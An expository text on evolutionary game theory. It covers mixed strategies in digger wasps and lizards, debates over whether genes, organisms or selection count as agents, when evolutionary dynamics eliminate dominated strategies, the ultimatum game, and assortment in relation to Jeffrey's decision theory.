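The second model is based on the fact that wasps often abandon burrows that have become temporarily unsuitable. A wasp can dig a burrow or enter an existing one. Entering saves the work of digging, but the wasp cannot tell whether the owner has left, so two wasps sometimes share a burrow by accident. Entering should benefit a wasp more while it is rare, because there are plenty of empty burrows, and less as it becomes common. This frequency dependence could keep digging and entering in balance. The model's numerical predictions fitted one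 population very well but failed in the other.

The balance seems to be between decisions to dig and decisions to enter, rather than between kinds of wasp. In Brockmann and Dawkins (1979), *Joint Nesting in a Digger Wasp as an Evolutionarily Stable Preadaptation*, individuals did not specialise in digging or entering, and there was little sign that some were consistently better at nesting than others. This fits the reading in which each individual randomises. Brockmann, Grafen and Dawkins tried replacing the word "strategy" with "decision", meaning a moment at which the animal commits its future time to a course of action. Their case is good for one population, but its failure in the other makes the species as a whole weaker evidence for a mixed ESS.

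### Three kinds of male lizard

The male side-blotched lizard, *Uta stansburiana*, seemed for thirty years to be the clearest case of fixed types. Barry Sinervo and Curtis Lively studied a population on a 250-metre sandstone outcrop in California from 1990 to 1995, and Hilbe (2025) reproduces their paper in *An introduction to evolutionary game theory*. Orange-throated males are very aggressive and defend large territories. Blue-throated males are less aggressive and defend smaller ones. Yellow-throated males hold no territory, look like females and sneak matings.

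Each year from 1991 to 1995, Sinervo and Lively mapped the home ranges of marked lizards, including 62 to 127 males. They measured a male's success by counting the females that only he had access to, plus his share of the females whose ranges overlapped with those of several males. Blue males were common in 1991, orange in 1992, yellow in 1993 and 1994, and blue again in 1995.

The effects of neighbours matched this order. In 1993, an orange male gained exclusive access to 1.10 more females for each blue neighbour. In 1992, a yellow male gained exclusive access to 0.23 more females for each orange neighbour, plus a share in others worth 0.54. Blue males gained a share worth 0.25 for each yellow neighbour. Each colour could therefore invade another, as in Rock–Scissors–Paper. Some of these estimates rest on few encounters, since orange males in 1993 had only 0.09 blue neighbours on average.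 The five years also cover only one cycle.

Throat colour also appeared to be strongly inherited, with a heritability of 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 1. Later models therefore treated the colours as produced by three variants of one gene. In *The genetics, evolution, and maintenance of a biological rock-paper-scissors game* (2026), Corl, Guzman and colleagues, including Sinervo, found only two. They compared the genomes of 44 orange and 45 blue males and traced the difference to a single region, which has an orange and a blue variant. Every orange male had two copies of the orange variant, and 42 of the blue males had at least one copy of the blue variant. Yellow males had no variant of their own, and 16 of the 20 had at least one copy of the blue variant.

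Corl and colleagues propose that a male with the blue variant becomes blue if he wins a territory and yellow if he doesn't. Field workers have seen yellow males turn blue late in the breeding season, usually when a territory becomes free. The proposal predicts that blue and yellow males should become common in the same years, whereas with three competing variants their frequencies would have a slight tendency to move in opposite directions. Fourteen years of survey data fit the proposal better.

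The lizards therefore combine an inherited difference, between orange and the rest, with behaviour that depends on circumstances, as in Harsanyi's account. The two genetic variants can both persist only if they do equally well in the long run, but blue and yellow males need not do equally well. A male without a territory may do worse as a sneaker than a blue male does, but still better than he would by staying blue.

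The arrangement may also help the cycle last. In simulations by Corl and colleagues, Rock–Scissors–Paper competition kept the colours in the population more reliably with two variants and flexible males than with three variants. A small population can lose a variant by chance, and the cycle stops if one of the three types disappears. When males are flexible, yellow males can reappear as long as the blue variant survives.

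## Genes, organisms and the question of who the agent is

A male side-blotched lizard passes on gene variants, but the lizard itself fights for territory, and a male with the blue variant may be blue or yellow. Classical game theory did not need to separate what is inherited from what competes, because a single player chose the strategy, carried it out and received the payoff. When strategies are inherited, different things fill these roles, and biologists and philosophers disagree about which of them, if any, should be called the player.

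### Replicators, vehicles and interactors

In *The Selfish Gene* (1976), Dawkins used the word *replicator* for anything that is copied. *The Extended Phenotype* (1982) paired it with *vehicle*, a unit such as a body that houses replicators and works to preserve and spread them. If a variant of a gene makes an animal more likely to play Hawk, the variant is a replicator and the animal its vehicle. The animal dies, and sexual reproduction breaks up its combination of genes, but copies of the variant can last for a very long time.

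The philosopher David Hull had proposed a slightly different term in 1980, *interactor*, for something that meets its environment as a whole, so that its success or failure affects which replicators leave more copies. Unlike a vehicle, which is defined by what it carries, an interactor is defined by what it does, so a gene can itself be an interactor if it competes directly with other genes inside a cell. In the Hawk–Dove game, the interactor receives the payoff and the replicator's share grows or shrinks. The model connects the two by assuming that offspring have their parent's strategy.

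Peter Godfrey-Smith argues in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009) that natural selection can occur without replicators. It needs a population whose members vary, whose offspring inherit some of that variation, and whose differences affect how much they reproduce. He calls this a *Darwinian population*. Suppose three plants are 10, 11 and 12 centimetres tall and leave one, two and three offspring respectively, and each offspring inherits on average half its parent's difference from the mean. Average height rises from 11 centimetres to about 11.2, even if no offspring is exactly as tall as its parent.

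The replicator equation is stricter about inheritance, because it tracks the shares of types whose offspring are the same type as their parents. It therefore suits Hawks and Doves better than the waiting times in the war of attrition, if offspring wait only roughly as long as their parents did.

### Candidates for the agent

Genes in the same body sometimes benefit from different outcomes, and these conflicts are the best reason for treating the gene as the agent. *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), by the philosopher Samir Okasha, gives the example of flowering plants in which genes in the mitochondria, which supply a cell's energy, stop the plant from making pollen. Seeds get their mitochondria only from the plant that bears them. Suppose a normal plant bears 100 seeds and fathers another 100, while a plant without pollen saves enough resources to bear 110. A mitochondrial gene then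 reaches 110 seeds instead of 100. A gene in the cell nucleus, which passes to half of a plant's offspring, reaches 55 instead of 100. The mitochondrial gene spreads, although a biologist who treated the plant as the agent would expect it to keep making pollen.

Biologists speak of conflict between the genes an animal got from its mother and those it got from its father. Gardner (2019), in *The agent concept is a scientific tool*, a review of Okasha's book, argues that the gene in such conflicts has to be a particular piece of DNA, because a variant present in many bodies came from the mother in some and the father in others, so it cannot be on either side. Dawkins's selfish gene is instead the variant itself, counted across all its copies. On Gardner's reading a gene can be altruistic, because one piece of DNA may lose by helping a relative that carries another copy.

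Most genes have little opportunity to spread by harming the body. When an animal makes eggs or sperm, each of its two copies of a gene normally has an even chance of getting into any one of them. A gene can then spread only by helping the whole animal reproduce. Okasha compares this to a veil of ignorance, behind which people do not know what position they will occupy and so have no reason to favour any particular one. This even chance supports treating the organism as the agent, provided the organism has what he calls *unity of purpose*, meaning that its traits evolved because they contributed to a single goal, its own fitness.

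In a review of *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, Wilson objects that, if unity is read strictly, a single trait that evolved for another reason would disqualify an organism as an agent, and perhaps no organism would pass. If unity is a matter of degree, it is less clear when a biologist should stop treating the organism as the agent and turn to its genes. The same question arises for groups. In *Samir Okasha on the Philosophy of Agency and Evolution*, an interview with the physicist Sean Carroll, Okasha contrasts a honeybee colony with a buffalo herd. The colony's workers forage, defend the nest and tend the queen's brood without reproducing, while the herd is little more than a number of buffalo living together.

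Some disputes between these candidates are only about wording. In Wilson's example, red fire ant workers that carry one variant of a gene kill queens that have only the rival variant. A biologist can describe the same events as one variant eliminating its rival or as ants recognising and attacking certain queens. The case of the plants without pollen is different, because the gene's interests and the plant's lead to different predictions, and only one is right.

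The replicator equation tracks strategies rather than genes or organisms, and treats each strategy as a type with many carriers. Potochnik, in *Modeling Social and Evolutionary Games*, points out that this makes the theory flexible, since payoffs can stand for the reproduction of organisms or for the cultural success of strategies. When people imitate one another, only the strategy multiplies.

A strategy in this sense does not behave like an agent pursuing payoffs, though. In the Hawk–Dove game with V = 2 and C = 6, the Hawks' combined payoff, per member of the population, is x(2 − 4x), where x is their share. This is greatest when x is one quarter, so an agent that controlled every Hawk and wanted the largest total would keep the share there. Selection instead raises the share to one third, because a Hawk earns more than a Dove until that point, and the total falls from 0.25 to 0.22. Saying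 that the strategy's goal is to be common would only restate the fact that it spreads.

The remaining answer is that there is no agent. Maynard Smith wrote in his 1982 book, in a passage Potochnik quotes, that population genetics can lead to certain quantities being maximised at equilibrium, but "Nothing is implied about intention". Godfrey-Smith calls the agential view "something of a trap". He accepts that it is useful in some contexts, but thinks people who start to picture replicators furthering their own replication find it hard to stop and make mistakes on basic questions. Veit (2021), in *Agential thinking*, supports the warning with evidence from psychology. In 1944 Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed adults an animation of two triangles and a circle moving in and out of a square, and the viewers attributed intentions to the shapes.

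The philosopher Daniel Dennett, who defends agential language, complained that he had expected Godfrey-Smith's book to give embarrassing examples of biologists misled by such language, but found none. Gardner defends the idea on the grounds that biologists use it to make predictions. They ask what an organism with a certain goal would do and compare the answer with what real organisms do, without claiming that any trait is perfect. He compares this to a model of a rabbit population that allows fractions of a rabbit. The plants without pollen show that the method can mislead biologists who choose the wrong agent, but not that it is useless.

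*Biological agency: a concept without a research program* argues that it is theoretically unsound to claim that organisms have a capacity for goal-directed activity which neither bodily mechanisms nor natural selection can explain. This criticism does not apply to Gardner's method, which requires only that organisms be treated as if they had goals.

### Selection as the one who chooses

Okasha distinguishes two uses of agential language, which he calls type 1 and type 2. In type 1, a biologist treats an evolved organism as an agent, for example by saying that a cactus grows spines to protect itself. In type 2, the biologist treats natural selection as the agent, as in saying that nature chose the spines. Maynard Smith came close to type 2 in his 1972 essay, where, as Grüne-Yanoff notes, he compared selection's role in animal fights to that of human reason in human conflicts.

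Okasha thinks we are often justified in calling organisms agents but should avoid calling selection one. Huneman (2020) sets out his reasons in *Exploring the Conceptual Foundations of Post-Hamiltonian Evolutionary Biology*. A rational chooser ranks the options and takes the best, so the ranking must stay the same while the choice is being made. A changing environment can alter the ranking, and selection itself alters it when payoffs depend on how common each strategy is. In Hawk–Dove, the ranking reverses as the share of Hawks passes one third.

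Fisher's *fundamental theorem of natural selection*, published in 1930, equates an increase in average fitness with a measure of the genetic variation in fitness. Because that measure is never negative, selection might seem to have the goal of raising average fitness. Defenders of the theorem usually read it as describing only the direct effect of selection, not the effects of changes in the environment.

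The Hawk–Dove game shows how much this can leave out. In the population with 10% Hawks from the section on replicator dynamics, the growing share of Hawks would raise the average payoff by 0.044 per unit of time if each type's payoff stayed fixed. This is exactly the variance of the payoffs. But each type's payoff falls as Hawks spread, which lowers the average by 0.082, so overall it falls by 0.038. If the second effect is called a deterioration of the environment, that environment is the other animals, and it deteriorates because selection favours Hawks. Okasha doubts that the two effects can be separated in principle, and in this game they are parts of one process.

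Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, explains that Darwinism rules out a goal for the evolutionary process, but the organisms it produces can still behave in goal-directed ways. For example, a swallow flying south can have the goal of reaching a warmer climate.

### Grafen's maximising organism

Alan Grafen has tried to prove that biologists can legitimately treat organisms as agents. In his *Formal Darwinism* project, an organism resembles an agent choosing from a set of possible traits, with a function that scores each one. Grafen proves links between this choice and changes in gene frequencies. If every organism has the best trait available, selection has no differences to act on and no other available trait could spread, and the converse also holds.

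When relatives interact, the score has to be *inclusive fitness*, which counts an organism's effects on its own reproduction plus its effects on its relatives' reproduction, weighted by how closely they are related. In the previous section's Hawk–Dove game between relatives, with a 1/8 chance of sharing a strategy by descent, selection favoured playing Hawk 26% of the time. Two reasoning players who each valued the other's payoff at an eighth of their own would also be in equilibrium at 26%.

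Huneman reports two of Okasha's objections to the general proof. One is that Grafen assumes that the effects of different individuals' behaviour on fitness add up, which is often untrue. In Hawk–Dove, an animal that switches from Dove to Hawk lowers a Dove opponent's payoff by 1 but a Hawk opponent's by 4. The match at 26% shows that the analogy can still hold in such cases, but the proof does not guarantee it.

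The other objection is that organisms have no fixed quantity to maximise when payoffs depend on frequency. Hawk's score is 2 − 4x, so it changes whenever the population does. One could define the goal as doing as well as possible against the present population, but selection keeps changing the population and so would keep changing the goal. Okasha also examined adaptive dynamics, which biologists developed to study this kind of selection, and concluded that it does not justify treating organisms as fitness maximisers either.

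Organisms can be described as if they maximise fitness when their population settles at a stable equilibrium. Okasha (2022), in *Function in the Light of Frequency-Dependent Selection*, writes that every individual's trait is then a best response to the rest of the population, but that this need not be so if the population never reaches equilibrium. In the circling Rock–Scissors–Paper population of an earlier section, more than half the players could earn more with another move at almost any moment. Whether organisms in a particular species act as if maximising fitness is therefore an empirical question, as Okasha also concludes.

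### What still comes from outside

In the population model, each strategy is part of every other strategy's environment, so no chooser outside the population decides what a Dove will face.

The modeller still supplies the list of strategies, the payoff table and the rule that turns payoff into growth. In nature, nobody chooses these things. They depend on mutation and development, on the animals' bodies and surroundings, and on how offspring inherit traits. The modeller's choices are therefore claims about the animals, and they may be wrong.

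An example that Potochnik takes from the biologist Joan Roughgarden shows how much a model's result depends on its list of strategies. Two birds share a nest, and each can guard it or forage. If one guards while the other forages, the guard gets 4 and the forager 2. If both guard they get 1 each, and if both forage they get nothing. If these are the only strategies, selection leads to one sex always guarding and the other always foraging. But birds that can signal to each other, and perhaps threaten or bargain, might take turns, which would give each an average of 3. The ability to negotiate would then evolve, and each pair would work out its own division of labour. Potochnik uses the example to argue that biologists have exaggerated the difference between inherited strategies and choices, since animals also adjust their behaviour during their lives. Some of the classical player's ability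 to choose may therefore return to the model as an inherited trait, but only if the modeller includes it.

The payoff table is fixed only in the sense that its entries stay the same as the strategies' shares of the population change. A Hawk's average payoff falls as Hawks spread because it meets other Hawks more often, but each Hawk in such a fight always loses 2. In some games, covered in another section, strategies alter the entries too.

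Taylor and Jonker still thought the ESS more important than their own equation, partly because the equation needed "an assumption about the way in which fitness is translated into growth" (quoted by Grüne-Yanoff). The ESS assumes only that strategies with higher payoffs leave more copies. The equation's extra assumption can determine the outcome, as it did in Rock–Scissors–Paper, where the mix of strategies circled under continuous reproduction but spiralled outwards with separate generations.

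## Does selection produce rational behaviour?

One of the economists' main hopes was that selection would lead individuals who do no reasoning to behave as rational players would. Taylor and Jonker's worry about how fitness turns into growth matters for this hope. The easiest test is whether selection removes a *strictly dominated* strategy, one that earns less than some other strategy whatever everyone else does. A rational player can reject it without predicting what the others will do. If selection cannot remove these strategies, it is unlikely to produce behaviour that takes more demanding reasoning to reach.

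### Why dominated strategies usually die out

Ethan Akin proved in 1980 that the replicator dynamics eliminate any strategy that another pure strategy strictly dominates, if both are present at the start. Each strategy's share of the population grows at a proportional rate equal to its payoff minus the population average. The average cancels in the ratio of the two shares, so the ratio grows at a proportional rate equal to the difference between the two payoffs.

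In the Prisoner's Dilemma with Axelrod's payoffs, a defector earns 2 more than a cooperator against a cooperator and 1 more against a defector. The ratio of defectors to cooperators therefore grows at a rate of at least 1, multiplying by at least 2.7 in each unit of time. Even if only one individual in a thousand defects at the start, defectors outnumber cooperators within seven units. The ratio grows without limit, so the cooperators' share shrinks toward zero. This result holds even if the population never settles, because cooperation, the dominated strategy, loses ground in every population state.

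*Deterministic monotone dynamics and dominated strategies* (Viossat, 2011) surveys the extensions of this result. John Nachbar showed in 1990 that it holds for every *monotonic* dynamic, meaning one in which a strategy with a higher payoff always has a higher proportional growth rate. Monotonicity is not necessary, however. *Ordinal Imitative Dynamics* (2019) studies a rule under which people copy others who did better, by however little. This rule is not monotonic, but strategies that another pure strategy dominates still disappear. They also disappear in *Nested replicator dynamics, nested logit choice, and similarity-based learning* (2024), where the similarity between strategies affects how people revise their choices and therefore how fast a dominated strategy dies out.

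### Domination by a mixture

A mixed strategy can dominate a pure strategy that no other pure strategy dominates. Viossat uses a game of this form:

| | Opponents play L | Opponents play R |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | 9 | 1 |
| **M** | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| **B** | 1 | 9 |

A strategy that plays T half the time and B half the time earns 5 against any opponent, so it strictly dominates M. If the opponents alternate between L and R for equal periods, T and B each grow at an average rate of 5 under the replicator dynamics and M grows at 4.5, before subtracting the population's average payoff. M therefore dies out.

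Now suppose the payoffs are food, and growth equals the square root of the food, because each extra item adds less to an animal's reproduction. T and B then grow at 3 in good periods and 1 in bad ones, which averages 2. M always grows at about 2.12, so it takes over. Growth still rises with payoff, but a steady supply of 4.5 now produces more growth than a fluctuating supply that averages 5. An animal that alternated between T and B quickly enough to receive a steady 5 would grow at about 2.24 and beat M, but no animal in this population does that.

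In 1996 Josef Hofbauer and Jörgen Weibull found a condition that prevents strategies dominated by a mixture from surviving. Whenever a mixture earns more than a pure strategy, the average growth rate of the strategies in the mixture, weighted by their probabilities, must exceed the growth rate of the pure strategy. If growth depends only on a strategy's own payoff, each extra unit of payoff must add at least as much growth as the one before. The replicator equation meets this condition because every unit adds the same amount. A rule based on the square root of payoff does not, because each unit adds less. Hofbauer and Weibull also showed that a dominated strategy can survive without an artificial schedule of opponents. They added a fourth strategy, dominated by an equal mixture of the other three, to a version of Rock–Scissors–Paper, and the population's own cycling kept it from dying out.

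Eddie Dekel and Suzanne Scotchmer showed in 1992 that separate generations can have the same effect as the square root. If the payoffs in the table are numbers of offspring, T multiplies by 9 in one generation and by 1 in the next, for a total of 9, while M multiplies by 4.5 in each, for a total of 20.25, and takes over. Adding a background fitness to every entry weakens the effect, and once that fitness exceeds 11.25, T and B outgrow M again, as they do under the continuous equation. A strategy that another pure strategy dominates dies out in either case.

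All these results assume that growth rises with payoff. Ruiz-Serra, Ay and Harré (2026), in *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games*, study a rule under which it does not. They apply the replicator equation to an agent planning its move against an opponent, so the shares are the agent's probabilities for its own actions. An action's score is the sum of its payoffs, each multiplied by the logarithm of the probability that the opponent makes the corresponding move. With Axelrod's payoffs, defection's score minus cooperation's is 2 ln(c) + ln(d), where c and d are the probabilities that the opponent cooperates and defects. Both logarithms are negative, so cooperation always scores higher and takes over, even though it is the dominated strategy. This does not contradict Akin, because the payoffs themselves no longer set the growth rates. The result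 would matter in practice only if some learners score their options this way.

### The feeble twin

People who do not simply imitate can also try a strategy that nobody around them is using. Dynamics that allow this are called *innovative*. Hofbauer and Sandholm (2010), in *Survival of Dominated Strategies under Evolutionary Dynamics*, considered every deterministic dynamic that meets four requirements:

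- *Continuity*: small changes in the payoffs or the population state cause only small changes in how fast the shares grow or shrink.
- *Positive correlation*: whenever the shares are changing, there is a positive correlation between the strategies' payoffs and their growth rates.
- *Nash stationarity*: the population comes to rest only at a Nash equilibrium.
- *Innovation*: if the population is not at a Nash equilibrium and an unused strategy is a best reply, some people take it up.

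They proved that for every such dynamic there is a game in which a strictly dominated strategy survives from most starting points.

Suppose a win in Rock–Scissors–Paper is worth 1 and a loss is worth −2. People occasionally pick a strategy at random from the full list, and if it is doing better than their own, they switch to it with a probability proportional to the difference. Under this rule, called the Smith dynamic, the population moves away from equal shares and ends up cycling. Suppose we then add a fourth strategy, Twin, which earns exactly what Scissors earns. When Paper is common, people losing with Rock switch to Scissors and to Twin at the same rate, so the shares of these two strategies become equal.

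If all of Twin's payoffs then fall by a small amount d, Scissors strictly dominates Twin. Twin players switch to Scissors, but slowly, because the difference is only d. Meanwhile, whenever Paper becomes common, Rock and Paper players see that Twin is doing much better than their own strategy, and some switch to it. They can do this without knowing that Scissors is slightly better. If d is small enough, these newcomers replace the players who leave.

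Twin can survive even when its penalty, d, is large compared with the payoff of 1 for a win. In Hofbauer and Sandholm's numerical analysis of this game, Twin's share repeatedly reaches at least 10% when d is 0.31 or less, and at least 1% even when d is 0.66. These thresholds depend on the rule people use to switch strategies. If they compare a strategy's payoff with the population's average instead of with their own payoff, Twin reaches 10% only when d is 0.14 or less, because people doing badly no longer switch to Twin when it is better than their own strategy but below average.

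For the general proof, Hofbauer and Sandholm constructed the hypnodisk game, in which no dynamic that meets the requirements can settle down. The game has three strategies, so its population states can be drawn as points in a triangle, with equal shares at the centre. Inside a small circle around the centre, a strategy earns more the more common it is, so positive correlation pushes the population outwards. Outside a larger circle, a strategy earns less the more common it is, which pushes the population inwards. Between the circles, the payoffs change gradually from one pattern to the other, and no state there is an equilibrium. Unless it starts exactly at the centre, the population ends up in this ring and circulates there for ever.

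Hofbauer and Sandholm then added a twin of the third strategy, a copy with the same payoffs. As the population circles, the twin is a best reply whenever the third strategy is. By innovation, some people take up the twin even if nobody was using it, so the population cannot keep circling without it. By continuity, slightly reducing the twin's payoff changes the cycle only slightly, so the twin survives even though it is now dominated. The theorem guarantees only that its share stays above some positive level. If the dynamic treats all strategies alike, the share repeatedly rises above one sixth. In the versions based on Rock–Scissors–Paper, they could replace one sixth with any number below one half by changing the payoffs so that the cycle surrounds a state where Scissors is more common.

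A dominated strategy can survive in this way only while the population's mix of strategies keeps changing. If the mix settles, it settles at a Nash equilibrium, where nobody uses a dominated strategy.

The theorem does not apply to the replicator equation, which satisfies neither Nash stationarity nor innovation. But Hofbauer and Sandholm argue that the equation's success is fragile. Under the replicator equation, two identical strategies keep whatever ratio they started with, so even a tiny penalty for one of them makes the ratio drift steadily against it. If something else also pulls the two shares towards equality, a small penalty shifts the balance only slightly. In a game where a loss has a payoff of −1.1 and a win has a payoff of 1, a mixture of nine parts imitation to one part Smith's rule is enough to keep the penalised strategy from dying out.

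If people always switch to the best reply, dominated strategies die out because they are never the best reply. But this rule violates continuity, because a tiny change in payoffs can redirect everyone who is revising their strategy. When people choose the best reply with small random errors, a dominated copy of another strategy, with very slightly lower payoffs, can reach nearly two sevenths of the population.

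One objection is that people will stop using a strategy once they notice it is dominated. Hofbauer and Sandholm agree, but doubt that people always notice. In a complicated game with many participants, people may not know what every strategy would earn in every situation, and they are most likely to rely on rules of thumb in such games.

### Imitation that favours rare or common strategies

Mertikopoulos and Viossat (2022), in *Survival of dominated strategies under imitation dynamics*, showed that imitation can preserve dominated strategies, although Hofbauer and Sandholm's result had seemed to imply that only innovation could. The usual models of imitation assume that someone considering a change of strategy meets one other person at random, so the chance of considering a strategy equals its share of the population. Small changes to this assumption can allow a dominated strategy to survive.

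Suppose A always earns 10 and B always earns 8. A player who is reconsidering looks for someone with the other strategy, and tries once more if the first person they meet plays the same strategy as they do. If they find someone, they copy that person with a probability proportional to that person's payoff. If a and b are the shares of A and B, an A player finds a B player with probability b + ab, and a B player finds an A player with probability a + ab. The flow from A to B is therefore proportional to 8ab(1 + a), and the flow from B to A to 10ab(1 + b). The population settles where these are equal, with a at two thirds and b at one third. Players of the more common strategy make a second attempt more often, so they have more chances to switch. With two attempts, B survives whenever it earns more than half as much as A.

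The people in this example do not compare payoffs, so some of them move from A, with a payoff of 10, to B, with a payoff of 8. If they switched only to better strategies, nobody would leave A for B, and B would disappear. But Mertikopoulos and Viossat proved that a dominated strategy can survive even among people who do compare payoffs, if the population keeps cycling. They used the hypnodisk game with a feeble twin, a dominated copy of one of its strategies. If imitation favours rare strategies, then for any level below one half, there are versions of the game in which the twin's share eventually stays above that level.

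If imitation favours common strategies, as when people meet several others and consider copying what most of them do, the dominated twin can spread to nearly the whole population. It must start out more common than the strategy that dominates it, so that people keep meeting majorities who use it.

Mertikopoulos and Viossat also describe a rule that connects the replicator equation with Smith's. People who are reconsidering meet several others, list the different strategies they have seen, and pick one from the list at random to consider. Someone who meets one Rock player, two Paper players and two Scissors players considers each strategy with probability one third, although only one of the five plays Rock. If people meet only one other player, the rule gives ordinary imitation. If they meet a very large number, they see every strategy in use, and the rule becomes Smith's.

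They regard the neutrality of the standard imitation models as a legacy of biology, since the replicator equation began as a model of natural selection and was only later used to model imitation. Neutrality is easier to justify in breeding populations, because a strategy's new carriers are the offspring of its old ones. The conclusion that selection eliminates dominated strategies is therefore more secure for inherited behaviour than for copied behaviour, although economists wanted it to hold for people.

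### The ultimatum game

Game theorists also usually assume that reasoning players avoid *weakly dominated* strategies. A strategy is weakly dominated if some other strategy never does worse and sometimes does better. The ultimatum game shows why selection may fail to eliminate such strategies. A proposer suggests how to divide a sum of money, and a responder accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. A responder who cares only about money should accept any positive offer, and a proposer who knows this should offer as little as possible. This reasoning from the last move to the first is called *backward induction*. In experiments, however, many people offer close to half and many refuse small offers.

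Ken Binmore, John Gale and Larry Samuelson (1995), in *Learning to Be Imperfect: The Ultimatum Game*, studied a small version with only two possible offers. Everyone accepts the fair offer, so the only question for a responder is what to do about the low one. The proposer's payoff is on the left:

| | Responder accepts low offers | Responder refuses low offers |
|---|---|---|
| **Proposer makes a fair offer** | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
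| **Proposer makes a low offer** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

Backward induction leads to a low offer that the responder accepts. In other equilibria, every proposer makes a fair offer and at least a third of responders would refuse a low one. A proposer who made a low offer would then earn at most 2, which is no more than a fair offer earns. Refusing is weakly dominated, but since nobody makes low offers, the refusers earn as much as other responders.

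With separate populations of proposers and responders, let f be the share of proposers who make fair offers and q the share of responders who refuse low ones. Under the replicator dynamics, f changes at the rate f(1 − f)(3q − 1), and q falls at the rate q(1 − q)(1 − f). Selection therefore always works against refusers, but only in proportion to the share of low offers. When q is above one third, low offers are also becoming rarer.

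The outcome depends on whether low offers disappear before the share of responders who refuse them falls below one third. Suppose half of the proposers start out making fair offers. If 70% of responders start out refusing low offers, that share falls to about 50% and stops, because by then all the offers are fair. If 60% start out refusing, the share falls below one third while some proposers are still making low offers. Low offers then become profitable again, and the population ends at the result of backward induction. The starting share of refusers that separates the two outcomes is two thirds.

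When proposers make rare mistakes, responders who refuse low offers earn less, as in van Damme's example, but responders' own mistakes create some new refusers. Suppose that people in both populations occasionally switch to one of their two strategies at random. When such switches are rare, a state in which almost all offers are fair can last only if responders switch at least about six times as often as proposers. If they switch ten times as often, about 47% of responders keep refusing low offers.

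Binmore, Gale and Samuelson argued that responders are likely to be the more careless side. A responder who would refuse low offers loses almost nothing while such offers are rare, and so has little reason to learn to accept them. The three concluded that economists predicting laboratory behaviour should not rely on backward induction alone. Their explanation doesn't require responders to resent unfairness, but doesn't rule it out. It depends on how often each side errs, which the payoffs alone do not determine.

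### Meeting one's own kind

In every case so far, all strategies face the same opponents in the same proportions. Akin's argument relies on this, because a payoff table compares two strategies against the same opponent. When like tends to meet like, which is called assortment, a strictly dominated strategy can spread even under the replicator equation.

Consider a Prisoner's Dilemma in which helping costs the helper 1 and gives the partner 3. Whatever the partner does, an individual who withholds help is 1 better off, so withholding strictly dominates helping. Suppose each individual meets its own type with probability r, and otherwise meets a random member of the population, of whom a share x are helpers. A helper then meets another helper with probability r + (1 − r)x, and a withholder meets a helper with probability (1 − r)x. Their average payoffs are:

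- Helpers earn 3[r + (1 − r)x] − 1
- Withholders earn 3(1 − r)x

The difference is 3r − 1, which does not depend on x. Helping therefore spreads whenever r exceeds one third, however rare helpers are, and eventually takes over. With r at one half and 10% helpers, a helper's partner helps 55% of the time and a withholder's partner 5%, so helpers earn 0.65 on average and withholders 0.15. Yet any of these helpers would have earned 1 more by withholding help from the partner it met.

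Selection favours altruism when r exceeds the cost divided by the benefit. When r measures relatedness, this is Hamilton's rule for altruism between relatives. Assortment does not require individuals to recognise their relatives. If the young stay near their birthplace, their neighbours will often be siblings that inherited the same strategy.

### Jeffrey's decision theory

The philosopher Brian Skyrms noticed that the calculation for helpers and withholders matches one side of a dispute about rational choice, over which probabilities a person should use to weigh the possible results of an act. Leonard Savage's decision theory uses the same probabilities for the circumstances whichever act the person is considering. Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* uses the probabilities of the circumstances given that the person performs the act being considered. The two can disagree when an act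 is evidence about something it does not cause.

The standard example is Newcomb's problem. A very reliable predictor has put either a million dollars or nothing into a closed box, next to an open box that contains a thousand. The predictor put the million in only if it expected the person to take the closed box alone. On Jeffrey's calculation, the person should take only the closed box, because people who do so nearly always find a million. Causal decision theorists reply with a dominance argument: the money is already there or not, so taking both boxes yields a thousand more in either case.

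Skyrms (1994) argued in *Darwin Meets the Logic of Decision* that Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* provides the right framework for evolutionary games with correlated meetings. When individuals meet at random, every strategy's fitness is averaged over the same population shares, as in Savage's formula. With assortment, each strategy's fitness is averaged over the opponents that its own carriers meet. A helper's fitness of 0.65 is the value Jeffrey's formula gives to helping if 55% of helpers' partners help, compared with 5% of non-helpers' partners. Selection thus favours the act with the higher conditional payoff, even when the other act dominates and causal decision theory therefore recommends it.

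Skyrms also adapted evolutionary stability to such populations. Jeffrey had suggested that a decision should be *ratifiable*, meaning that it still looks best to someone who has settled on it. The corresponding test for a strategy is whether it earns more than a rare alternative, given the meeting probabilities that hold when nearly everyone has it. If nearly everyone helps, a helper earns 2. A rare withholder meets another withholder with probability r and a helper otherwise, so it earns 3(1 − r). Helping passes the test when r is above one third, the same condition as before.

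### Whether a correlation is a reason to act

The main objection is that a fact about who meets whom does not give an individual a reason to act. The philosopher Elliott Sober made this point in 1998 against what he called the heuristic of personification, the practice of predicting what will evolve by asking what a rational individual would choose to maximise its fitness. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, such an individual would reason that its partner's behaviour is already settled and would withhold help. With enough assortment, however, helping evolves, so the heuristic gives the wrong answer.

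Siblings illustrate the objection. They behave alike because they have the same parents, so an animal that helps may have a sibling that helps. But withholding help on one occasion does not change what the sibling inherited, because the animal's act is only a sign of that inheritance. The correlation between strategies raises the average payoff of helpers, but no helper can improve its own payoff by helping.

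One reply is that Skyrms's argument is about how to calculate fitness, and so about which strategies spread. It does not require animals to reason as Jeffrey recommends, or imply that people should. On this reading, Skyrms and Sober agree about what evolves. Sober also accepted that his conclusion depends on dominance being a correct rule for rational choice. Someone who would take only the closed box in Newcomb's problem can reject that rule. If they do, the Prisoner's Dilemma with assortment is not a counterexample to the heuristic.

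A defender of causal decision theory can also reply by asking what is being chosen. Suppose a parent could decide whether all its young will be helpers or withholders, in a population where everyone else helps and r is one half. Withholders would meet one another half the time and earn 1.5 on average, while helpers would earn 2. The parent's decision affects both the young and the partners they meet, so dominance does not apply and causal reasoning recommends helping. Selection compares inherited strategies in much the same way. A mutation shared by several siblings affects the strategies of the partners each one meets, whereas one animal's choice on one occasion does not.

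The evolution of helping also does not show that individuals reason in Jeffrey's way. Suppose an animal cares about its partner's payoff half as much as its own, as selection among full siblings might lead it to. Helping lowers its own payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by 3, which it values at 1.5. Ordinary causal reasoning, which treats the partner's behaviour as fixed, then leads it to help. An observer who saw only that it helped could not tell whether it had unusual beliefs about evidence or cared about its partner's welfare.

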